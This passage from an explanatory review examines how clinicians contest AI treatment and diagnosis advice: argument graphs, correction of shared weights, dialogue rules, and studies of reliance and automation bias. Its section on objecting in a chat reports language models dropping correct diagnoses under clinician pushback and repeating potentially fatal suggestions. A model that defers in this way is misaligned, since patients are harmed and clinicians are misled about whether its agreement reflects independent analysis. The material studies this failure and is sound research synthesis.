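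The researchers compared ArgEval with two other methods. One asks an LLM directly how strongly it recommends each treatment. The other, ArgLLMs-O, has the LLM write new arguments for every patient and treatment. All three methods used the same guideline passages and the same two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. ArgEval had eight versions, which differed in the depth of the graph, the starting score of the recommendation, and whether the LLM received a template with critical questions.

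| Model and method | Scores that match the correct answer | Quality of the ranking (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, asked directly | 87.8% | 0.958 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgLLMs-O | 84.3–86.8% | 0.963–0.974 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 0.851–0.965 |
| Qwen3-30B, asked directly | 86.3% | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgLLMs-O | 82.2–86.2% | 0.974–0.982 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval | 62.8–88.2% | 0.896–0.978 |

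One version of ArgEval with Qwen3-30B matched more answers than any other method, but the same version with gpt-oss-20b matched only 70.1%. A hospital could not have known in advance which version to choose, so the best score overstates the system's performance. The results probably vary so widely because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient, and this shared graph is also what makes corrections last. ArgEval needs much less computation, however. No version generated more than 2.3 million tokens (pieces of text) over the whole test, compared with at least 5.4 million for the direct method and almost 20 million for ArgLLMs-O.

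The matching rule is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If each range includes its endpoints, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every answer. The ranking scores are a useful check because they depend on the order of the treatments.

### What one contested case changed

To show the effect of a correction, Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval with moderate results and contested its advice for the 85-year-old man. They made the corrections themselves, so the case study doesn't show whether a practising clinician could find and fix the same faults. The system had correctly given its highest score, 0.99, to a short course of radiotherapy with a dose of 40 gray (Gy). It also scored a longer 60 Gy course and surgery at 0.51 each, just above temozolomide at 0.50, although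 the rules recommended neither the longer course nor surgery for him.

The graph already contained the right objections to surgery, but the LLM had failed to infer from the word "thalamus" that they applied. The researchers added this connection to the definitions of two facts, and the score for surgery fell to 0.02.

For the longer course of radiotherapy, the researchers changed base scores. Four arguments supported the treatment because the patient functioned well, and two attacked it because shorter courses usually suit older people better. The researchers lowered the supporting arguments from between 0.87 and 0.93 to 0.75 each, and raised the attacking arguments from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. These are fairly large changes, but under DF-QuAD they move the result only from 0.515 to just under 0.5, partly because the combined support from four strong arguments stays almost 1 even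 after each is lowered.

Over the full test, the share of matching answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, and the ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. The net gain was about 250 answers, only two of them for the contested patient, so the correction clearly improved results for other patients too. The correction also put ArgEval ahead of every other method that used gpt-oss-20b, although its lead over the direct method was only about three answers out of 3,240.

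The gain would probably be smaller in a hospital. A third of the test patients had tumours in the thalamus, which are rare among adults with glioblastoma, so one clarification could change many of the test answers. The test also includes nobody between 60 and 75, the range where arguments about age are hardest to apply. The argument against surgery in older people starts to apply at 65, and the new radiotherapy scores may have made the advice worse for some people in this range. Dejl and colleagues report the overall gain but not how many correct answers became wrong.

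The other methods received no correction. Someone could have added a sentence about the thalamus to the direct method's instructions, and it would also have applied to every later patient. But anyone can calculate the effect of a new base score by hand, by tracing it through the graph, which is not possible for an added sentence.

### Reaching a desired result

The two corrections have different justifications. Surgeons cannot safely remove most tumours from the thalamus, and that is true whatever score anyone wants the software to produce. But the paper gives no medical reason for 0.75 or 0.97. The case for these numbers is that they bring the total just below 0.5.

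Software can find such numbers. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) study graphs in which each link also has a weight between 0 and 1. The weight multiplies the strength that an argument passes along the link, so a strong argument can have little effect. Their contestability problem is to find weights that give a chosen argument a desired final strength.

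Yin and colleagues first establish which results are possible. In the earlier drug example, every link has full weight, and the contraindication at 0.7 lowers the recommendation to 0.49. Setting the weights of both attacks to 0 gives the highest possible result, 0.90, while setting the weight of the support to 0 gives the lowest, 0.09. Yin and colleagues prove that each value in between can be reached with some set of weights. A clinician who could adjust the weights freely could therefore make the software recommend or reject this drug without adding any fact about the patient.

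The method then measures the rate at which the result changes when each weight changes slightly. In the example, the rate is 0.40 for the support, −0.21 for the contraindication and −0.06 for the side effects. The algorithm moves each weight in proportion to its rate, recalculates, and repeats until the result is within 0.01 of the target. The support is already at full weight, so the algorithm mainly reduces the contraindication. Lowering that weight alone from 1 to 0.95 is enough to bring the drug's result back above 0.5.

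Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs with up to 100 arguments, and on denser ones built like small neural networks. It reached the target every time, on average within 1.5 seconds for the first group and within 12.5 seconds for the largest graphs in the second. But the random graphs had no medical content, and each target was halfway between the lowest and highest possible results. The tests therefore show only that the algorithm can produce a requested answer, whether or not that answer is right.

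In the paper's main example, a user thinks that a film deserves 0.3 instead of 0.83, so the algorithm adjusts how much acting or writing counts. This is reasonable because the user's taste is the standard. Some medical weights also depend on preference. If Mary, the fictional breast cancer patient, cares less about hair loss than the software assumed, the weight on hair loss should change until the ranking reflects her view. But whether a drug damages the kidneys doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a clinician who wants that argument to count for less should have to give a reason that would still hold if the result went the other way.

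A good check is to apply the new weight to patients whose advice nobody disputed. If 0.95 is the right weight for the contraindication, the advice for those patients should stay acceptable. If the advice gets worse, the change probably only made the graph agree with one clinician. For future work, Yin and colleagues propose finding one set of weights that produces the desired results in several cases at once. That would make it harder to tune the weights to a single case, though someone would still have to decide which results to aim for.

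### Objecting in a chat

A clinician who objects in a chat can't see how much weight the LLM gives the objection, and a poor objection may have as much influence as a good one. The best evidence on this comes from diagnosis rather than treatment. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Varying how much the models reasoned before answering gave 21 configurations. The models had to list possible diagnoses, propose the next steps to investigate them, and choose a final diagnosis.

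In one experiment, the models received a clinician's view before generating their own. The researchers wrote these views from the published cases. An expert version included the correct diagnosis, and a misleading version left it out and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently. The expert version raised the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and every configuration improved. Some of this gain is copying, because the answer was on the expert's list. The misleading version lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

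The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated 246 of the misleading next steps for possible harm, from mild to fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning repeated 11.1%. These results are the experiment's closest evidence about treatment, because some steps in the study delayed a necessary intervention.

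Another experiment tested objections directly. After a model chose a diagnosis, a clinician argued for a different one, which was correct if the model was wrong and plausible but incorrect if the model was right.

| Model | Changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one | Changed a right diagnosis to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
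| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The gap between the two columns matters more for contestation than either column alone. GPT-4o changed its answer after almost every objection, so a clinician can learn almost nothing from its agreement. Qwen3 with reasoning hardly ever changed its answer, so objecting to it is nearly useless. GPT-5 without reasoning was the best model in the table at distinguishing good objections from bad ones, but it still abandoned a correct diagnosis almost half the time. The gaps are only rough measures because the columns cover different cases, and the ones a model got wrong may have been harder. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

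Giving reasons for an incorrect objection made one model more likely to accept it and another less likely. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician supplied supporting reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician only named another diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the correct diagnosis less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but defer to the clinician's authority when no reasons are given. Earlier work similarly found that LLMs change correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?"

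Hospitals can reduce some of this influence without retraining a model. In tests on three models, adding a statement that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input, and kept the benefit of expert input. Another method is to run each question 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. With this method, models repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%, and retained 73.1% of the helpful ones. But the extra runs cost more, and with either method the clinician still doesn't learn why a recommendation changed.

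A clinician's false argument changes the result in both a chat and an argument graph. In the graph, the argument stays visible, so a colleague can find it, whereas a chat model may present the clinician's mistake as independent analysis.

### Rules for answering a challenge

A system can also limit how anyone may respond to an objection. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, designed rules for discussions between medical experts, who may be people or software. They based the rules partly on 14 papers about how medical experts communicate, many of them on the meetings where specialists discuss cancer patients.

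Participants choose from a fixed set of moves. They can state an observation, a conclusion, a piece of advice or a concern, and they can ask each other to explain, justify or clarify. An expert asked to justify a statement must do so or retract it. A participant who disagrees with advice may ask for a justification or offer different advice, but may not give a counter-argument straight away. This makes discussions longer, but it records the reasons.

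The worked example is about diagnosis. A psychologist suspects depression, and an endocrinologist suspects an underactive thyroid. After they agree on several blood tests, two of the three experts want to stop. The psychologist refuses because nobody has answered a suggestion to test one more hormone. The others reopen the discussion, ask why, and explain that the test isn't needed yet, and everyone then agrees to stop.

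Requiring unanimous consent protects objections that others ignore. But any statement left unchallenged when the discussion ends counts as agreed. Shaheen and colleagues assume that participants are assertive and cooperative, although their literature review lists hierarchy as a reason people stay silent. A junior doctor who is unsure about a dose might say nothing, and the record would show agreement. For treatment decisions, recording "not discussed" separately from "agreed" would be safer.

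*TumorBoard*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies stricter rules to a group of LLM agents that advise on brain tumours. Separate agents cover scans, tissue samples, molecular tests, guidelines and treatment. They enter claims in a shared ledger with links to the evidence, and another agent, the critic, looks for faults such as an outdated guideline or an overlooked contraindication. When the critic challenges a claim, the agent that made it must add new evidence, lower its confidence, revise the claim, or ask for human review.

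In TumorBoard, a challenged agent can't simply insist that it is right, which prevents some empty arguments. But none of the four responses lets it defend a sound claim with evidence it has already given. In the experts' dialogue game, by contrast, a participant can answer a challenge by stating the reason for a claim. A baseless challenge in TumorBoard could therefore lower confidence in a good recommendation, especially because each recommendation takes the lowest confidence of any claim it depends on. This would matter more if clinicians could issue challenges, because the system would then have to handle mistaken objections from people it might defer to.

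In a test on 360 brain tumour cases, 3.9% of TumorBoard's recommendations were harmful, compared with 6.9% without the critic. A final safety check, which can block a recommendation or defer it to a human, also reduced harm. It is unclear by how much, because the paper gives harm rates of 6.8% and 11.7% for two versions that both appear to differ from the full system only in lacking this check. The check also increased unnecessary deferrals by 4.3 percentage points. No clinician challenged the system during the test, so the results are stronger evidence for structured criticism between agents than for contestation by doctors.

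### Who may change the shared graph?

Neither set of rules specifies when an objection about one patient should change the advice for everyone. ArgEval makes such a change technically easy, but Dejl and colleagues don't describe who may approve one, how to test it beforehand or how to undo it. A hospital would need to settle all of these questions before letting clinicians edit a shared graph.

The treating clinician should be able to correct a patient fact immediately, with the old value kept on record. Changes to arguments, base scores, conditions or the treatment list need a second opinion, because a clinician may generalise from one memorable patient. The committee that already approves a hospital's drug policies could review these changes with the relevant specialists and someone who understands the calculation. Without that person, the committee might not notice that cutting four scores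 to 0.75 barely changes the result, or that a weight of 0.95 can reverse it.

Review takes time, and the patient may need treatment today, so the clinician can override the recommendation while the proposed change is pending. If the objection suggests that the advice is dangerous, the hospital should suspend it for everyone before investigating, as Kaiser's leaders did with their preventive care reminders.

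Before approving a change, the committee could run the old and new graphs on the same past patients and list every recommendation that differs. This is quick for a new base score or condition because the program only has to recalculate. A new definition of a fact takes more work, since an LLM has to reread the case descriptions and may extract slightly different facts each time. Specialists should then judge the changed recommendations without knowing which graph produced them. They should count improvements and new errors separately, because an overall gain can hide harm to a small group of patients.

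The choice of past patients matters as much as their number. The committee should include patients close to any threshold, such as those in their late sixties when a condition refers to age, and should leave out the patient who prompted the objection. It also can't treat past prescriptions as the correct answers, because they only show what clinicians did. A change that produces different prescriptions may be the improvement the objector wanted.

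To undo a change, a hospital needs a copy of the old graph and a record of which version produced each recommendation, so that it can find and check on patients whose treatment a faulty change may have affected. TumorBoard's ledger is a useful model because a new finding replaces an old one without deleting it. Later corrections may also depend on the one being removed. If a committee lowers one argument's score and later weakens the opposing argument to compensate, restoring only the first score would create a new error.

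When a guideline changes, someone has to run ArgEval's first stage again. The LLM may then write different arguments with different scores, and any correction that exists only in the old graph is lost. The hospital should therefore keep each correction in a separate file with the reason for it, and the committee should decide whether it still applies.

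## Do clinicians reject wrong advice and keep right advice?

A committee that changes shared advice when clinicians object needs to know how often those objections are right. An override rate can't show this, because it counts correct and incorrect rejections alike.

Checking each recommendation against the right answer helps, but it doesn't show whether the advice influenced the person's answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, points out that a person whose answer matches correct advice may have chosen that answer anyway. When the advice and the final answer are both wrong, the advice may have misled the person, or the person may have made the same mistake alone.

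### What a study has to record

For each decision, researchers therefore need the clinician's answer before seeing the advice, the AI's advice, the clinician's final answer, and a reference standard that shows which answers were right. The first four rows of the table follow a scheme described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
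| Right | Wrong | Same as the first | The clinician rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to the AI's | The clinician accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to the AI's | The clinician accepted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Same as the first | The clinician rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
| Same as the AI's | Right or wrong | Any | Nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence |
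| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Either of the two | The answer is wrong whether or not the clinician accepts the advice |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for each kind of success:

- relative AI reliance = right advice accepted ÷ (right advice accepted + right advice rejected);
- relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected ÷ (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice accepted).

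Both formulas count only cases where the initial answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. A study needs both results, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first formula and 0% on the second.

Few studies have measured whether professionals reject wrong AI advice and keep right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments from many fields that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, and the participants in 20 of those experiments were novices.

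Treatment decisions are harder to classify in the table than diagnoses, because a clinician who switches from one acceptable dose to another has made neither error. If an expert panel has scored every option, researchers can instead check whether the clinician's final choice scored higher or lower than the first.

### An example from diagnosis

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) recorded all four items. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees in Seoul each examined 100 photographs of eardrums and classified each one as chronic otitis media (visible as a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum), or neither. Three months later they examined the same photographs in a different order, with the AI's answer on the screen but no explanation or confidence score. The reference standard was the agreed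 judgement of two experienced otologists.

The 13 clinicians made 1,300 assessments. In 499 of these, the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's. The clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of the 499 cases, and 379 of the accepted answers were right. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final answer was right in 33 of those. Across all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

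Yi and colleagues don't report how often the rejected advice was right, but a range can be calculated from their figures. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 photographs, so 65 of the 1,300 assessments involved wrong advice. Combining this with the other counts gives the following split of the 499 disagreements. Some values are ranges because a few corrected errors could belong to either of two groups.

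| AI advice | Clinician accepted it | Clinician rejected it | Share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 379 | 64–69 | about 85% |
| Wrong | 16 | 35–40 | about 70% |

The clinicians could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they accepted right advice far more often. But most of their rejections were mistakes. In another 9 to 14 assessments, the clinician's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

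Experience affected both errors.

| Result | Otology professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it differed | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting the AI's answer | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Right answers lost | 15 of 300 | 11 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

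The professors were more accurate than the senior residents before seeing the AI's suggestions but less accurate afterward. The senior residents accepted the AI's answer more often. Some of the professors' errors came from correctly placing an ear in the "neither" group, then calling it diseased after seeing the AI's suggestion. With only three professors, one person's habits could account for much of this pattern.

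Not every change was due to the AI. In 33 of the 46 answers that went from right to wrong, the AI had also given the correct answer, so its advice is very unlikely to have caused the error. Yi and colleagues attribute these errors to ordinary variation between two readings three months apart. The same variation, or three more months of experience, may also have produced some of the 384 corrections. The study can't show how many, because it had no group that read the photographs twice without AI.

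### Why the AI's accuracy matters

Accepting the AI's advice looks good in these results because the AI was nearly always right. Copying all its answers would have scored 95%, while the clinicians scored 64% alone and 90% with its help. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing assisted decisions with what the human or the AI achieves alone, and with the best possible combination of the two. In the ear study, always choosing correctly between the clinician's answer and the AI's would have scored about 98%. The clinicians were therefore right in some cases where the AI was wrong, but they rejected too much good advice.

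The same clinician behaviour would produce different figures with a less accurate AI. Suppose the AI had been right in half of the 499 disagreements, and the clinicians had still accepted 85% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. About 74% of the accepted recommendations would have been right, compared with 96% in the study, and about 82% of the rejected ones would have been wrong, compared with a little over a third. A hospital therefore can't use the 96% figure to measure its clinicians' judgement, or expect it to hold for another system.

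The AI may also be less accurate in a clinic than on this set. Yi and colleagues excluded every photograph on which the two otologists disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. They also excluded ears that were entirely normal.

Clinicians can do much worse when wrong advice is more common and they have reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment, also on diagnosis, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

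*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, found more favourable results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements) in 6.5% of an LLM's responses, and cardiologists who oversaw the LLM caught most of them. An invented finding may be easier to catch than a wrong judgement, because the clinician can check it against the record.

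### When outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician who accepts wrong advice may discover the error later by seeing whether patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments on treatment, with a total of 223 physicians, to test whether physicians learn from such outcomes.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new, unproven drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

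The labels had no relation to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect in either group. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which is 50 for the first experiment and 0 for the second.

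| Measure | Experiment 1: drug works equally well for both groups | Experiment 2: drug works for neither group |
|---|---|---|
| Drug given to "high sensitivity" patients | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Drug given to "low sensitivity" patients | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effect of the label on treatment (d) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Effectiveness rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
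| Effect of the label on the rating (d) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The effect size *d* is the average difference between the two groups of patients, divided by how much that difference varies between physicians. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The labels therefore had a large effect on who received the drug and a medium to large effect on what physicians believed about it afterwards.

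Giving the drug more often to "high sensitivity" patients was reasonable at first, when the label was the only information available. The ratings are harder to defend because they came after 60 outcomes. A single physician might have seen a difference between the groups by chance, since each treated only about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. But over a hundred physicians these errors would cancel out, because chance would favour each group equally often. They didn't, so the average gap reflects a bias in how physicians interpreted the results.

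Part of the explanation may be that physicians' own choices made the label look correct. In the first experiment, an average physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover and 14 of the 30 others. This difference arose entirely because more of the "high sensitivity" patients got the drug. To discover that the label was wrong, the physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups instead of total recoveries. In the second experiment, the physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average physician left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

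The physicians' mistakes in the two experiments would harm patients in different ways. A physician in the first experiment withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, so roughly six or seven fewer patients recovered. Physicians in the second gave a useless drug to many patients and believed that it worked, even for the group the AI had predicted would respond poorly. In practice, the useless drug could have replaced an effective treatment.

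The physicians showed automation bias, since they relied on the AI even though the evidence against it was on their screens. After the first experiment, they still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted whom they treated. But the effect may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public in a version of the task that did not describe the labels as AI-based. The new experiments also had no comparison group of physicians who saw labels from another source.

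The participants came from an online survey platform and reported themselves to be physicians, though two screening questions asked about this again. They had no patient history, laboratory results or colleague to consult. They also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, and many may have assumed that someone had, as they would with a system their hospital had bought. Physicians are trained to follow tested classifications, and abandoning one after a few dozen patients would often be a mistake. The experiments are good evidence that physicians may not recognize wrong advice from outcomes alone, but they can't show how often this happens on a ward.

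Hospitals should therefore compare outcomes systematically. A monthly report comparing recovery among treated patients in the two groups would have made the error in the first experiment obvious. Real patients differ in more ways than the fictitious ones, so analysts would also have to account for how ill each group was.

### Which design features help?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 healthcare professionals, for features of systems and clinicians that change the quality of AI-assisted decisions. Of these studies, 36 concerned diagnosis and only three concerned prescribing. Two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI.

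The most consistent finding, from nine of ten studies, is that wrong advice makes clinicians' decisions worse. Clinicians still agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and felt less confident after receiving it. In two studies, experts followed wrong advice less often than other clinicians. The evidence on how to help clinicians resist wrong advice is much weaker.

| Design feature | What the studies found | How consistent is it? |
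|---|---|---|
| Explaining the advice | Performance improved in 5 studies, did not change in 6 and got worse in 2 | Inconsistent |
| Explaining this patient's result instead of the model in general | Better performance in one study, more agreement with the AI in another | Two studies with different outcomes |
| Showing how certain the AI is | Better diagnoses in one study, but worse ones when the AI was highly certain | Too few studies |
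| Showing the advice before the clinician decides | Better performance than showing it afterwards | One study |
| Wording the advice as an instruction | More agreement with the AI | One study, which doesn't show that the extra agreement was justified |

Explanations help less than hoped partly because they can make any advice more persuasive. In three of the studies, clinicians accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. In others, a poor explanation revealed that the advice was poor, and clinicians trusted it less. In an experiment described in *Explain To Decide*, explanations affected how often people accepted right advice, but had no significant effect on how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported on a study of skin images, whose participants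 included primary care physicians, in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

Results outside medicine are just as mixed. Design changes improved appropriate reliance in seven of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Jackson and colleagues argue that designers should aim for trust that matches how well the system performs compared with the clinician, instead of trying to raise trust. This explains why the same feature can help in one study and harm in another. A persuasive explanation is useful when the AI is right more often than the clinician, as in the ear study, and dangerous when it isn't. None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on how well they were doing with the AI, although this seems an obvious way to correct misplaced trust.

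### Designs that prompt an objection

Some designs try to make clinicians think critically before they accept advice. The simplest asks for the clinician's own answer before showing the AI's advice. This keeps the AI from influencing the first judgement and provides the data needed to measure reliance. Vinas and colleagues suggest testing this order because their physicians always saw the label before deciding. But in the only study in the scoping review that compared the two orders, the results favoured showing the AI's advice first. Clinicians who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, even when the advice is right. One study isn't enough to settle the question, and the best order probably depends on whether clinicians in that setting tend to accept too much or too little advice.

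The system can also respond to the clinician's own answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person is likely to make. In one version the system predicted that choice, and in another the participant entered a choice before seeing the advice. In an experiment with 628 people who recommended exercises, contrastive explanations improved later decisions without AI more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, with no loss of accuracy. The study did not test clinicians. In the vancomycin case, a contrastive explanation might give the reason the model recommends less than the pharmacist ordered, and the pharmacist could then dispute that reason.

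Other designs present evidence for and against each option. Miller proposed this approach, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system helps the clinician test the options under consideration instead of recommending one. An argument graph already contains the material for such a display. There is little evidence that such displays improve decisions, though. In the evaluation of *CHORAL*, displaying competing interpretations of a patient's data made the most difference to how well clinicians felt supported in recognising alternatives. Clinicians also went back to the patient's data when they saw disagreements on the screen. The evaluation didn't establish whether they relied on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

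"Judicial" protocols present opposing cases, as lawyers do before a judge. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested one on the diagnosis of spinal fractures. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists examined 18 difficult X-rays and recorded a diagnosis for each. They then saw two versions of the image, one with areas highlighted to support a diagnosis of fracture and the other with different areas highlighted to oppose it, and could change their answer. The highlighting was meant to persuade and was not necessarily accurate.

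Clinicians were no less accurate with the two arguments than without them. Experienced clinicians improved significantly on complex cases, while less experienced ones became somewhat more confident but not significantly more accurate. Fregosi suggests in *How to Explain in XAI?* that weighing two explanations may have overloaded the less experienced group. This would be a serious drawback, because junior clinicians often need the most help.

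The experiment can't show that the opposing arguments caused the improvement, because nobody took a second look at the X-rays without them and no group received a single recommendation for comparison. Fregosi also writes that 57% of participants rated the support as useful, significantly more than chance. That figure presumably counts individual ratings, since 57% of 16 people is about nine, which would not be significant.

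A later study by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, is designed to make the missing comparison. Medical students and clinicians each receive ten written cases. For the first five, a single system recommends a diagnosis. For the other five, either one system presents two rival diagnoses, or two systems each argue for one. Fregosi expected the single recommendation to produce higher accuracy, and the opposing arguments to produce more confidence and a stronger sense of responsibility. The paper describes a study in progress and contains no results, and none appear to be public yet.

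The results, when they arrive, may provide little evidence about how to catch wrong advice. In Fregosi's plan, the single system is 80% accurate, so each participant receives only one wrong recommendation. Every participant also sees the single recommendations before the opposing arguments, so practice could improve the later answers.

Judicial protocols might suit treatment decisions better than diagnosis, since more than one treatment is often reasonable. For a patient with an infected joint, one argument could favour a higher dose of vancomycin so that enough of the drug reaches the joint, and the other could favour a lower dose to protect the kidneys. As with DF-QuAD, developers would first need a rule that excludes any drug the patient is severely allergic to. Otherwise, the system would have to argue for giving that drug.

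### What extra scrutiny costs

Any design that makes clinicians more critical of AI advice is likely to make them reject some good advice too. In the ear study, a prompt that persuaded clinicians to reject all 16 wrong recommendations they accepted would have saved at most 13 right answers. If it had also led them to reject 13 of the 379 right recommendations, or about 3.4%, they would have lost as many right answers. With an AI that accurate, a prompt would need to be very selective to do more good than harm.

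The balance also depends on how much each error harms the patient. An overdose that injures the kidneys may be much worse than a missed chance to improve an acceptable dose. For dangerous drugs, a hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary rejections to prevent one harmful order, but it should make that tradeoff openly and check how often each error occurs.

Rejecting good advice also harms performance in other areas of diagnosis. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), people who decided on referrals with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone. Only 2.3% of participants preferred AI support without explanations, even though explanations did not raise their performance to the AI's level.

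Nobody has properly measured how much time it takes clinicians to enter a first answer and read two opposing arguments. Clinicians in the ear study took a median of three seconds per photograph, with or without AI. If these steps had added ten seconds, that time would have more than quadrupled. Fregosi's account of the spinal fracture study gives no reading times. Treatment decisions take longer than three seconds, but a clinician may make dozens in a day, and one who is already running late may learn to click through prompts as quickly as alerts.

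It makes sense to reserve extra scrutiny for decisions where it is most likely to help, such as recommendations that could cause serious harm, cases unlike those in the system's training data, and results that depend on one doubtful argument. The system would also have to interrupt occasionally when the clinician and the AI agree, because if both have made the same mistake, no disagreement will prompt a second look.

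## How do evaluations with specialists measure usefulness, trust and oversight?

The developers of several recent systems showed the output to a few specialists and asked for their opinions, rather than comparing clinicians' decisions before and after seeing the advice. This is quicker and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But it doesn't measure oversight, that is, whether clinicians catch wrong advice before it reaches the patient and let right advice through.

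### What each instrument can show

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) used most of the common instruments in one study. Their software, AICare, predicts the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth too early. It charts the risk over successive visits and lists the factors behind it, and an LLM writes a summary with some advice. The study is about predicting risk rather than choosing a treatment.

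Sixteen participants each assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain display of the same kind of records. After each set of five, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which averages six ratings, such as mental demand and frustration, into a score from 0 to 100. At the end, they rated AICare on the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements about ease of use, and on a trust scale of 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive". The researchers also timed the cases, recorded screens and interviewed nine participants.

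| Instrument | What it records | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Usability scale | How easy the software seems to use | Whether its advice is right |
| Workload scale | How demanding the task felt | Whether people saved effort by checking less |
| Trust scale | A general attitude to the system | Whether trust falls when the advice is wrong |
| Usefulness rating | An opinion of an output or a feature | Whether decisions improve |
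| Think-aloud session | Reasons, as the clinician forms them | How the clinician decides when silent and in a hurry |
| Interview | Experiences and objections in the clinician's own words | How often these problems occur |
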